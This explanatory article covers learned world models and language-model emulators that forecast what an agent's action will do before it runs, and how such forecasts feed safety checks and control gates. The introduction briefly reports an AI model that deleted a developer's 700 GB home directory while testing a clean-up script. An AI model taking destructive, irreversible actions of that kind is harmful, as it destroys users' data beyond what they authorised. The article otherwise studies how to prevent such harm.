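# Learned World Models and Language Models as Predictors of the Effects of an Agent's Actions

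## What is a learned predictor of an action's effects, and where does it sit in an agent?

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by acting on an environment, such as a computer, a website or a warehouse. A learned predictor of an action's effects is a model, trained on data, that takes the agent's current situation and a possible action and predicts what would follow. Because the prediction comes before the action runs, the agent can still choose a different action. The idea predates modern computing. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) traces the phrase "world model" to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running small-scale models of reality.

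Suppose a company asks an agent to free space on a server whose disk is nearly full. The agent proposes to delete several hundred gigabytes of old logs, which record who did what on the computer and when. Deleting them frees the space at once, but months later an auditor asks who opened the customer database in March, and nobody can answer. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a safety system for agents that operate computers, uses log-cleaning as its example of an action that looks reasonable but causes harm later. Accidents of this general sort happen. The developer Sebastien Guillemot lost 700 GB, his whole data folder and a week of work, when Anthropic's model Claude tested a clean-up script for temporary files, according to the August 2026 Tom's Hardware story *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*.

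### States, observations and transitions

The mathematics used to describe these predictors usually comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from reward. Its general framework is the partially observable Markov decision process. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) presents a version for agents that work across many environments and tasks.

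The state $s_t$ is the complete condition of the environment at step $t$, including every file on the server, every running process, and whether a copy of the logs exists on another machine. An observation $o_t$ is the part of the state that the agent sees, such as a directory listing. An action $a_t$ is what the agent does, here a delete command. The history $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ is everything the agent has seen and done so far. A policy $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ assigns a probability to each possible action given that history. The planner is the model or policy that proposes actions. In a language-model agent, the planner is the language model.

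The transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that the environment ends up in state $s'$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. For the delete command, nearly all the probability falls on states in which the logs are gone and the disk is emptier, and a little on states in which the command fails for lack of permission. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Nobody can write the function down for a real server, so a predictor learns an approximation $\hat P(s' \mid s, a)$, often from records of past behaviour. Those records can mislead where a hidden cause influenced both the actions and their results, which is called confounding.

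Partial observability means that the agent sees observations but never the state. For example, a directory listing does not show whether an archive server holds a second copy of the logs. The observation that follows an action can also omit what the action changed. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that deletes a file called report.txt. The terminal may print nothing informative, but a later attempt to read the file should produce an error. A model could therefore predict the next observation perfectly and still fail to track that the file is gone.

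If $O(o' \mid s')$ is the probability that state $s'$ produces observation $o'$, then the chance of seeing $o'$ after an action is

$$P(o' \mid s, a) = \sum_{s'} O(o' \mid s')\, P(s' \mid s, a).$$

This equation multiplies the probability of each state the action might lead to by the probability that the state would look like $o'$, then adds up the results. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) uses the continuous form of the equation. It also notes that the true state is often too large to fit into a language model's prompt, so the predictor works from a selection that may omit the detail that determines the outcome.

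Reward $r(s, a)$ is a number that measures progress on the task, and the planner seeks a policy that maximizes the expected total $\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t)$ over $T$ steps. If the designer rewards only free disk space, deleting the logs earns a high reward. The total accounts for the logs' value for a future audit only if the designer includes that value in the reward.

The horizon of a forecast is the number of steps ahead that it covers. At a horizon of one step, the log deletion frees space and does no visible damage; the failed audit lies hundreds or thousands of actions further on. One way to look that far is a rollout, in which a world model's own output becomes its next input:

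$$\hat s_{t+1} \sim \hat P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad \hat s_{t+2} \sim \hat P(\cdot \mid \hat s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}), \qquad \ldots$$

In a rollout, only the first step starts from the real situation. A rollout also needs the later actions $a_{t+1}, a_{t+2}, \ldots$, which must come from the planner or be assumed. A predictor can instead skip the intermediate states and predict directly whether there will be trouble at, say, step five. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls these two methods iterative and direct prediction. It counts the proposed action as step one, and its label for step three covers only the action at that step, so the label doesn't show whether steps one and two were safe.

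### A next state, a page of text or a single number

World Labs applies the term "world model" to systems that output pixels for people to view, simulators that output a usable state, and even systems that output actions. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) distinguishes a policy, which maps states to actions, from a world model, which maps a state and an action to the next state. This narrower definition is more useful for checking actions, but the predictors it covers still differ in what they output.

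A classical world model outputs the next state or observation as an image, a list of numbers, or a compact internal code that the model has learned. For the server, this might be a vector with one entry for free space and another for the number of log files. A planning algorithm can compute with such a prediction very quickly, but a person can seldom read it.

A language model used as an emulator outputs text or code that imitates the environment's reply. It is also a world model, since it forecasts an observation, but as the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) points out, people and programs can read, edit and verify its forecast and feed it back to an agent. *Qwen-AgentWorld*'s prompt for emulating a Linux terminal lists the machine's operating system, installed packages and free disk space, and the model must produce exactly what the terminal would print after each command. An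 extra instruction can set up a particular situation, such as a machine with 2 GB free on which a large software package should download in full and then fail while unpacking, with an error about lack of space. For phone apps, the same model writes the next screen as HTML. When the agent taps "Buy Now" on a product page, for example, the model writes the code of a checkout page.

An outcome predictor leaves the description out and returns a property of the result, usually a probability of success or harm. Given the history and the delete command, it might output 0.07. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, center their system on the probability that a proposed action is invalid given the task, the rules, the tool or the state of the environment. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, ask agents how likely they are to succeed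 before, during and after their work. Predicting an outcome is easier than modeling the world because the predictor can ignore everything about the future except the one property in question. However, a human reviewer can check a forecast such as "all access records before June will be gone; no backup found" against the facts, while 0.07 gives them nothing to inspect.

### From proposal to execution

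All of these predictors run after the planner has proposed an action and before the software that would execute it has run. *PROVISO* (2026) calls this the commitment point. With a predictor there, one step of the agent goes as follows.

1. The planner proposes an action: delete all logs older than 90 days.
2. The predictor forecasts the consequences: 300 GB freed, no access records left from before June.
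3. An evaluator judges the forecast against the task and the rules: the company must keep access records for a year, so the action breaks a rule.
4. A controller runs the action, sends it back for revision, or refuses it. Here the planner gets the objection and proposes to compress the logs and move them to an archive, and the new proposal goes through the same check.

The environment changes and returns a real observation only when the agent executes an action. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) write a simulated step in the world model $W$ as $S_{\text{pred}} = W(S_t, a_t)$ and a step in the real environment $E$ as $S_{t+1} = E(S_t, a_t)$. The real state is still $S_t$ after a simulated step, so an agent can try out a dozen ways of deleting files in the world model without losing any real files.

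The SafePred system of Chen and colleagues implements this loop. For each candidate action, a language model predicts the immediate change on the screen and the longer-term effect on the task, and lists the safety policies the action would violate. A fixed rule turns the list into a risk score. The agent picks among the candidates that score at or below a threshold $\tau$. If there are none, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and tries again, up to a set number of attempts.

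How much the forecast constrains the planner is a separate design choice. Zhao and colleagues distinguish an advisory arrangement, in which the planner may consult the predictor but can ignore it, from a constraining one, in which every eligible action must pass a gate and every revision must pass it again. Such a gate is a safety filter. It is also a predictive guardrail if it judges a language-model agent's actions by their predicted consequences.

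Steps 2 and 3 are easy to run together, and much depends on keeping them apart. "The logs will be gone" is a claim of fact. It is equally true on a bank's server and on a student's laptop, and only on the bank's server is it bad. Chen and colleagues put it flatly: "State prediction is not equivalent to risk prediction." The judgement needs something that no amount of knowledge about computers supplies, namely a statement of what the owner wants and forbids. So a harmful deletion can get through in two ways. The predictor may wrongly forecast that a backup will survive, or it may forecast the loss correctly while the evaluator has no rule about keeping records. Better training data would help with the former and do nothing for the latter. In SafePred a single prompt covers both jobs, and an outcome predictor folds both into one number, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which of them went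 wrong. (Some researchers would carry separation further and build AI out of distinct planning and predicting parts.)

The judgement also depends on how severe a failure would be. Zhang and colleagues compare a search that can be repeated harmlessly with an irreversible transfer, where each has a 20% chance of being wrong. They multiply the probability of failure $p$ by a consequence score $c$ between 0 and 1. With illustrative scores of 0.05 for searching the logs and 0.9 for deleting them, the expected losses are $0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.01$ and $0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. Their controller then chooses among six responses: run the action, verify it, try it in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the environment), ask the user what was meant, seek human approval, or abstain. It picks the one with the lowest sum of remaining expected loss, computation and demands on people's time. It cannot choose the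 sandbox for an irreversible action, so a permanent deletion with a high enough score would go to a human.

### Scoring the forecasts

For a world model the basic measure is one-step accuracy: how often it gets the immediate effect of one action right when it starts from the true state. For a predictor of harm, accuracy is the share of all its verdicts that are correct, and here the measure can mislead badly. Imagine 1,000 proposed clean-up actions, of which 20 would destroy records that somebody will need. A predictor flags 25 of them as harmful, with these results:

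| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 13 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 967 | 975 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is $(12 + 967)/1000 = 97.9\%$, while a predictor that never flags anything would score 98.0%. Zhao and colleagues warn that when most actions are harmless, correct verdicts on those actions keep accuracy high no matter how many dangerous ones the predictor misses.

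Precision is the share of warnings that are justified, $12/25 = 48\%$. Recall, or risk recall, is the share of truly harmful actions that the predictor flags, $12/20 = 60\%$. It is zero for the predictor that never flags anything. Flagging more readily tends to raise recall and lower precision, so how readily to flag depends on whether a missed deletion or a needless interruption does more harm. Zhao and colleagues also measure risk consistency, which is the share of cases, among those truly risky or flagged as risky, in which the predictor named at least one of the rules actually broken. A warning that deleting the logs will crash the web server counts as a success for recall but not for risk consistency, because it doesn't name a rule that the deletion breaks.

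Calibration applies to predictors that output probabilities. In the words of *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), "80% confidence should yield 80% success". Some of the agents that Kaddour and colleagues questioned predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time. Calibration is usually summarized by the expected calibration error, which groups forecasts into bins by stated probability, measures the gap in each bin between that probability and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps weighted by bin size. Suppose the predictor in the table gave each flagged action an 80% probability of harm and each of the others 1%. The true rate was 48% among the flagged actions, a gap of 32 points, and 0.8% among the rest, a gap of 0.2 points. Because flagged actions make up only 2.5% of the total, the expected calibration error is about 0.01, even though the predictor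 greatly overstates the risk of the actions that somebody has to decide about.

A perfectly calibrated predictor can also be useless. A predictor that assigned a 2% probability of harm to every action would have zero calibration error in this example, but it would not distinguish deleting a log from listing a directory. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) therefore also requires resolution, the ability to separate one kind of case from another. The Brier score measures both calibration and resolution. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for harm, 0 for none), so lower is better. The exaggerating predictor scores 0.0167, which is better than the constant 2% forecast's 0.0196.

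## How does reinforcement learning train a world model and plan with it?

A model-free agent learns from experience which actions tend to earn reward, without predicting how they will affect the environment. A model-based agent also learns a world model $\hat P(s' \mid s, a)$, which estimates the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It uses the model to compare plans before acting, or to simulate experience to train on. Researchers built these models to help agents earn high scores, and a model can do that well while giving a reviewer very little information about what an action will do.

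### Fitting the model to recorded transitions

Training begins with a set of $N$ recorded transitions $(s_n, a_n, s'_n)$, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. Maximum likelihood means choosing the parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded results as probable as possible. Where there are few states, this amounts to counting. If a delete command worked on 97 of 100 recorded attempts, the estimated chance that it works is 0.97. Where there are too many states to list, a neural network replaces the counts, and training adjusts $\theta$ to minimize the negative log-likelihood:

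$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \hat P_\theta(s'_n \mid s_n, a_n).$$

The loss is large when the model gave a low probability to something that happened.

For numerical states, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, use networks that output a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for each number in the next state. For a single number, the loss on one transition is then, up to constants,

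$$\frac{(s' - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2} + \log \sigma^2.$$

Suppose the network predicts that a clean-up will free 300 GB, but only 280 GB is freed. The loss is 8.61 if the network predicted a spread of $\sigma = 10$, 6.99 for $\sigma = 20$, and 9.25 for $\sigma = 100$. The loss is lowest when the predicted spread matches the size of the error, so the network learns to predict how noisy a result is as well as the result.

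This loss doesn't include a reward. Chua and colleagues count that as an advantage, since the same model can be used for a new task in the same environment. It also helps with checking, because one model of the server could be used both by a planner whose goal is to free space and by an evaluator whose goal is to keep access records.

### Planning by repeated rollouts

The most direct use of the model is to try out many action sequences in it and keep the best. Engineers call the method model predictive control. The algorithm of Chua and colleagues, PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), runs as follows, slightly simplified:

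```
D = transitions recorded while acting at random
for each trial:
    fit the world model to D
    for each time step:
        s = current real state
        repeat a few times:
            sample many action sequences a[1..H]
            for each sequence:
                make 20 copies ("particles") of s
                for k = 1..H:
                    add the particles' average reward for a[k] to the score
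                    move each particle to a next state drawn from the model
            sample the next batch nearer to the best-scoring sequences
        execute only the first action of the best sequence
        add the real transition to D
```

On the server, one candidate might be "compress the logs, copy them to the archive, delete the originals" and another "delete the originals". The planner rolls each one out, scores it, and executes a single action. Then it observes the real directory and plans again. Because each cycle starts from a real observation, a wrong forecast in one cycle doesn't carry over into the next. Errors still build up within a cycle, which is one reason to keep rollouts short.

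Replanning works well when a robot arm has drifted by a centimetre, because the next action can correct the error. It helps much less when the first action is an irreversible deletion, because the forecast has to be right before the action runs.

### Disagreement as a sign of ignorance

A forecast can be uncertain because the result is noisy or because the model was trained on too little data. More data reduces only the second kind of uncertainty. The variance $\sigma^2$ is meant to capture the noise, and Chua and colleagues warn that a network may output any variance on inputs unlike its training data. A small $\sigma$ is therefore no evidence that the network was trained on similar inputs.

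Their remedy is an ensemble of five networks. Each trains on its own resampled version of the data: $N$ draws, with replacement, from the $N$ recorded transitions. Where data are plentiful the networks end up with similar forecasts, and far from the data they diverge. If network $b$ of $B$ forecasts mean $\mu_b$ and variance $\sigma_b^2$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means, the total variance splits into two parts:

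$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \sigma_b^2}_{\text{noise}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} (\mu_b - \bar\mu)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

Suppose the five networks forecast that a familiar command, which deletes old logs, will free 298, 299, 300, 301 and 302 GB. For an unfamiliar command that prunes database snapshots, they forecast 40, 150, 300, 420 and 590 GB. Both averages are 300 GB, but the standard deviation of the forecasts is 1.4 GB for the log deletion and 194 GB for the snapshot command. A controller could run the log deletion and send the snapshot command to a person.

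PETS scores a plan by the average reward over its particles, so it doesn't penalize disagreement between them. If 19 particles earn 10 points and one loses 100, the average is 4.5, and the plan beats a safe one that always earns 4. A cautious checker would have to look at the worst particles instead. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) builds on PETS to design an agent for safety-critical settings.

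Agreement among the five networks is also weaker evidence about a prediction's reliability than disagreement is, because all five learn from the same records. If those records end before any auditor asks a question, all five will predict that nothing bad follows.

On the half-cheetah task, in which a simulated two-legged body learns to run, PETS needed 8 times fewer samples than Soft Actor-Critic and 125 times fewer than PPO, both leading model-free algorithms. When Chua and colleagues tested the parts of PETS separately, ensembles of networks that output variances generally did best at control, and a single network with no measure of uncertainty did worst.

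### Dyna: practising on imagined experience

PETS has to search afresh at every step. The alternative is to do the work beforehand, by training a policy on transitions that the model makes up. Richard Sutton introduced this idea in 1990 under the name Dyna, and Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, summarizes the early results. Dyna's model predicts the next state and the reward, one step ahead. After each real action the agent updates the model, then draws $k$ hypothetical transitions from it and learns from those exactly as it learns from real ones. In the version called Dyna-Q, the update for either kind is

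$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \beta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big],$$

where $Q(s,a)$ estimates the long-run reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$, $\beta$ sets the size of the update, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards.

Sutton tested a related version in a 6-by-9 maze with a reward only at the goal. Without imagined experience, the agent learned only the last step before the goal from its first successful trip, and about one more step from each later trip. With 100 imagined transitions per real one, it had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip.

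He then changed the maze. When he blocked the short path and opened a longer one, the version from the first experiment earned almost no more reward, while Dyna-Q found the new route after about 800 steps. When he left the old path open and added a shortcut, the only version that found it was one that gave a bonus to actions it had not tried for a long time, because its knowledge of them might be out of date. Any predictor that learns from records can go out of date in the same way. A model fitted before the company moved its archive server will keep forecasting the old arrangement until new data correct it.

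In a companion paper, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, Sutton notes that the agent does no planning between perceiving and acting. The world model has already shaped the policy, but the agent doesn't consult the model before each action. Using a Dyna-style model to check actions therefore means adding a step to the original design.

### Dreamer: forecasting in a compressed code

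Mazes have a few dozen states, whereas a camera image has thousands of pixels, most of them irrelevant to the task. Dreamer, a series of agents from Danijar Hafner and collaborators, compresses each image into a short code and forecasts the code. The space of such codes is called a latent space. The third version, DreamerV3, appeared in Nature in April 2025, where Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, give its main parts:

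$$\begin{aligned}
\text{memory:}\quad & h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\\
\text{encoder:}\quad & z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)\\
\text{forecast:}\quad & \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)\\
\text{decoder:}\quad & \hat o_t \sim p(\hat o_t \mid h_t, z_t)
\end{aligned}$$

The encoder computes the code $z_t$ with the observation $o_t$ in view. The forecast has to guess the same code from memory and past actions alone. Further outputs predict the reward and whether the episode continues. The loss has three terms,

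$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}.$$

The first term is the negative log-likelihood of the image, the reward and the continuation signal. The second trains the forecast to match the encoder's code, and the third, which has a small weight, trains the encoder to produce codes that are easier to forecast.

Dreamer trains its policy on 16-step rollouts that start from remembered situations. A separate network, the critic, estimates the reward beyond those 16 steps. In the real environment the policy acts without lookahead, as in Dyna. One benefit is faster training. *Dream to Control* (2019), which introduced the first Dreamer, reports about 3 hours per million steps, compared with 11 hours for a predecessor that planned online.

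With one fixed configuration, DreamerV3 matched or beat specialized algorithms across more than 150 tasks, including Atari games and simulated robots. It was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human data. Collecting a diamond requires finding or crafting a chain of 12 items. All ten training runs found diamonds within 100 million steps, about 100 days of game time, though *TransDreamerV3* (2025) notes that the agent solves the task only occasionally.

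The decoder is valuable for checking the model's predictions because it turns a predicted code back into an image that a person can inspect. Given five frames of a maze and a list of actions, DreamerV3 generates the next 45 frames. The decoder also helps the agent, since performance fell sharply when Hafner and colleagues stopped image reconstruction from shaping the codes. Some later designs work without it. *MuDreamer* (2024) learns without reconstructing pixels, and *TrojanWorld* (2026), a study of attacks on agents of this type, lists R2-Dreamer and TD-MPC2 as others that need no image reconstruction. Dropping the decoder reduces the effort spent on irrelevant detail but leaves reviewers without an image to inspect.

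### Learning from recorded video

DreamerV3 learned Minecraft by playing it, mistakes included. On a company's server or a physical robot, those mistakes would be real. Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, presented in September 2025, learns from recordings alone. It trains in three phases:

1. A network with 2 billion parameters learns to predict video from 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft, with their mouse and keyboard actions.
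2. The same network learns to imitate the players' actions and to predict reward.
3. The policy improves by reinforcement learning inside the world model, without touching the game.

In 1,000 test episodes of an hour each, the agent made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and obtained a diamond 0.7% of the time. An imitation agent built on Google's vision-language model Gemma 3 made the iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. Obtaining a diamond takes a human player about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and no earlier agent had learned to do it from recordings alone.

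In a separate test that bears more directly on prediction, a person tried to carry out 16 tasks inside the world model, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, while the model generated every frame in response to the controls. The person could complete 14 of the tasks in Dreamer 4 but only 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model, which tended to fill in large structures after the player had placed only a few blocks. However, Dreamer 4 keeps only 9.6 seconds of context, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. These are serious faults in a model used to check for side effects, because an object that matters may vanish from the forecast.

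Two details of the training help keep the network's forecasts from being biased toward success. Its predictions of the future can depend on the actions but not directly on the task, so giving it the goal of getting a diamond can't by itself make it predict a diamond. The part that predicts video also trains on an even sample of the recordings, without the extra successful clips used to train the policy, because those would make its forecasts too optimistic.

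Recordings with action labels are scarce, but Dreamer 4 needs few of them. With labels for 100 of the 2,541 hours, it recovered 85% of the benefit of full labelling on one measure of image accuracy and all of it on another. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) apply the same approach to physical robots in Meta's *V-JEPA 2*. They first train an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding patches and having the network predict a representation of what is missing. They then freeze the encoder and train a predictor on under 62 hours of robot video to forecast the representation of the next frame given an action. The robot uses the planning loop described above, with a picture of the desired result as its goal. It picked up and placed objects in two laboratories that had supplied no training data.

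V-JEPA 2 predicts representations rather than pixels so that it can leave out unpredictable details, such as the position of each blade of grass. This reduces the computation needed for planning. But it may also leave out details that matter, and a person can't read its predictions directly.

### MuZero: only what the planner needs

MuZero, from DeepMind, goes furthest in this direction. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, train it to predict only three quantities: the immediate reward, the value (the total reward to expect from here on) and the policy (which action the search will favour). Three functions do the work:

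$$z^0 = h(o_1, \ldots, o_t), \qquad (\hat r^k, z^k) = g(z^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (\hat p^k, \hat v^k) = f(z^k).$$

The function $h$ turns past observations into a hidden state $z^0$, $g$ moves the hidden state forward by one imagined action, and $f$ reads off a policy and a value. The training loss compares these predictions with what happened in play and what the search recommended, over five imagined steps:

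$$\sum_{k=0}^{5} \Big[\ell^r(r_{t+k}, \hat r^k) + \ell^v(G_{t+k}, \hat v^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, \hat p^k)\Big],$$

where $r_{t+k}$ is the reward received, $G_{t+k}$ the estimate of total reward from that point and $\pi_{t+k}$ the policy that the search produced. (A small penalty on large weights completes it.) No term compares $z^k$ with the real next state. In the paper's words, the hidden state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it".

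MuZero chooses each move by running a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of predicted futures and explores the promising branches more. It matched the superhuman play of its predecessor AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, which AlphaZero had. It also set a record across 57 Atari games.

The theory behind this is value equivalence. A model $\hat P$ is value-equivalent to the true transition function $P$, for a chosen set of policies and value functions, if both give the same one-step calculation of expected reward for every pair in the set. The part of that calculation that involves the next state is

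$$\sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

Suppose a clean-up script has a 90% chance of archiving the logs and a 10% chance of destroying them. If the reward counts only free disk space, both outcomes have the same value, say 50. A model that predicts certain destruction and one that predicts certain archiving therefore both give the correct expected value of 50. Both models work perfectly for planning with this reward but are useless for predicting whether the logs will survive. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that such a model can be correct about value while wrong about observations.

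MuZero can plan very well with its learned model without producing a forecast of side effects that a human or an evaluator could read. The model does predict an outcome, the value, but this omits whatever the reward omits. Changing the reward rule after training doesn't solve the problem, because the hidden state may no longer contain the facts the new rule depends on.

Even MuZero's value predictions are reliable only for some action sequences. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained MuZero agents on two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout, then compared the model's value predictions with the true values for every possible short sequence of actions. The errors were larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take. Search without guidance from the learned policy failed completely in two of the three environments. A checker built on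 such a model would be least accurate about unusual proposals, which are often the ones that most need checking.

Adding a decoder makes the model's imagined states partly readable. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero to reconstruct its observations as well, and it played about as strongly as before. In Go, the decoded boards stayed accurate for a few imagined moves but had blurred by the twentieth. In the Atari games, small moving objects such as the ball often smeared or vanished. The search trees for Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, contained impossible positions, including stones placed on occupied points and moves made after the game was over. Forecasts of the winner still stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game, and averaging over many imagined positions cancelled much of the remaining error. Because impossible positions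 could lie behind a good move, a reviewer could not have used the decoded boards to tell it from a bad one.

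## How does a language model act out a website, a tool or a computer?

MuZero forecasts in a code that nobody can read. A language model forecasts in text, and it needs no new machinery to do so. Such a model computes the probability of the next token (a word or a piece of one) given all the text before it. Suppose that text describes a server, lists the commands run so far with their output, and ends with a new command. The likeliest continuation is then the output of that command:

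$$\hat P(o_{t+1} \mid c, h_t, a_t) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_\theta(y_i \mid c, h_t, a_t, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}).$$

Here $c$ stands for the instructions, $h_t$ for the history and $y_1, \ldots, y_n$ for the tokens of the reply $o_{t+1}$. The product is the probability of the whole reply, so when the model samples the tokens one at a time, it samples a reply from its distribution over replies.

The training files for *Qwen-AgentWorld* put the agent's actions where a person's messages would normally go, and the environment's replies where the model's answers would go. The formula doesn't include the environment's state, so the model has to infer from the text which files exist in the environment. If the text doesn't make this clear, the model will usually produce a plausible reply anyway.

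### A prompt and its reply

*Qwen-AgentWorld*'s prompts have up to five parts: a task description, the permitted actions, the initial state, some worked examples, and an instruction that sets up a particular situation. A shortened prompt on that pattern, made up here for the server with the full disk, could read:

```
TASK      Act as a Linux terminal. Give exactly what it prints next.
ACTIONS   Shell commands.
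MACHINE   Ubuntu 22.04. Disk 500 GB, 6 GB free.
          /var/log/app holds 310 GB of logs, 300 GB of it
          older than 90 days.
HISTORY   (none)
COMMAND   find /var/log/app -mtime +90 -delete && df -h /
```

A good world model would produce this:

```
Filesystem      Size  Used Avail Use% Mounted on
/dev/sda1       500G  194G  306G  39% /
```

The forecast is correct, but it does not indicate any trouble with an auditor. It shows the freed space only because the last part of the command prints it.

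A different prompt gets more out of the same model. The predictor in *EvoBelief* (2026), a system for agents that revise their own beliefs about an environment, has to fill in a form about a draft action, and its prompt forbids it to propose, edit or authorize anything. For the log deletion, the main fields might come back as follows:

```
expected_outcome:   300 GB of application logs are deleted
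observable_change:  free space rises from 6 GB to 306 GB
action_feasibility: feasible
goal_alignment:     advances
critical_unknown:   whether another copy of these logs exists
```

The last field is the most useful to a reviewer because it records a missing fact, which a terminal emulator's output has no place for. A controller could then check the archive server before anything runs. "Advances" is the right answer here because the goal mentions only disk space.

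### RAP: searching over imagined states

Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, gave one language model both jobs. In their system, RAP (reasoning via planning), the model proposes actions under a prompt $c$ and predicts their results under another prompt $c'$:

$$a_t \sim p(a \mid s_t, c), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(s' \mid s_t, a_t, c').$$

The clearest example is Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. The state is a short text description of where each block is. Given an action such as picking up the orange block, the model predicts what changes for the blocks involved. RAP then adds the new conditions to the description and removes those that no longer hold. The list of legal moves comes from the puzzle's rules. The reward for each move combines the probability that the model itself would choose it and the number of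 goal conditions that the predicted state meets.

RAP then runs a Monte Carlo tree search, the method that MuZero uses, over these written states. At each state $s$ the search follows the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}},$$

where $Q$ is the estimated future reward, $N(s)$ counts visits to the state, $N(s,a)$ counts how often the search has tried the action there, and $w$ sets how much the search favours little-tried actions. With $w = 1$ and ten visits, an action with $Q = 0.6$ tried eight times scores 1.14, and one with $Q = 0.4$ tried twice scores 1.47. The search looks at the less promising action next, because it knows less about it. With a 33-billion-parameter model, RAP solved 64% of puzzles of two to six steps, where the same model reasoning straight through failed almost every time.

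The entire search takes place without any real observations. This can work in Blocksworld because a few sentences can describe everything that matters about the state. A company server's state is too complex to summarize this way, and if the model wrongly writes "a backup exists" near the top of the tree, every branch below it includes the same error.

### WebDreamer: describing what a click would do

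On the web an agent could in principle search by really clicking and then going back. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, point out that this breaks down on live sites, where submitting an order or changing a privacy setting may be impossible to undo. Their system, WebDreamer, follows the same replanning loop as PETS, with language models in place of the learned physics:

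1. The planner proposes several actions, and a language model strikes out those that look irrelevant.
2. For each remaining action, a world model (GPT-4o in the basic version) receives the screenshot and the action and describes in words what would change on the page.
3. For a horizon longer than one step, a language model proposes a next action on the strength of that description, and the world model predicts again.
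4. A language model scores each rollout as complete (1), on track (0.5) or wrong (0), and WebDreamer averages the scores over several rollouts.
5. The agent executes the best first action and looks at the real page.

In one illustration, the candidates are clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into a text box. Clicking "Electronics" gets the highest score, 0.8. In the scoring prompt, Gu and colleagues tell the model that the predicted changes may not match the real website, and instruct it to return a verdict of failure when they look unreasonable. In the main experiments they used a horizon of one step, which worked best.

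GPT-4o is slow and expensive for this purpose, so Dreamer-7B was trained as a smaller world model. To collect training data, a program started from randomly sampled web addresses and clicked, hovered, typed and selected, taking a screenshot before and after each action. A larger vision-language model compared the two screenshots and described what had changed. Dreamer-7B learned to write the same description from only the first screenshot and the action, using 3.1 million examples from 1.2 million addresses.

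The larger model had instructions to describe changes at a high level and skip trivial details. That suits a planner deciding where to click but is less suitable for a checker, because the larger model could omit a line of small print about refunds from the training descriptions as trivial, and the forecasts would then omit it too.

### WMA: predicting only what changes

*Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons not to train the model to produce the next page in full. Most of a page stays the same after a click, so most of the training signal rewards copying. Pages are also long. Even the accessibility tree, a stripped-down text version of a page made for screen readers, averages about 4,000 tokens. If a click changes 40 of those tokens, a model that copies the old page gets 99% of them right without having learned anything about what the click does.

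WMA (world-model-augmented web agent) builds its training targets from the difference between the page before an action and the page after it. An algorithm matches the elements of the two pages and lists which elements the site updated, deleted or added. A language model turns the list into a short description. An 8-billion-parameter model then learns to write that description from the user's instruction, the current page and the action.

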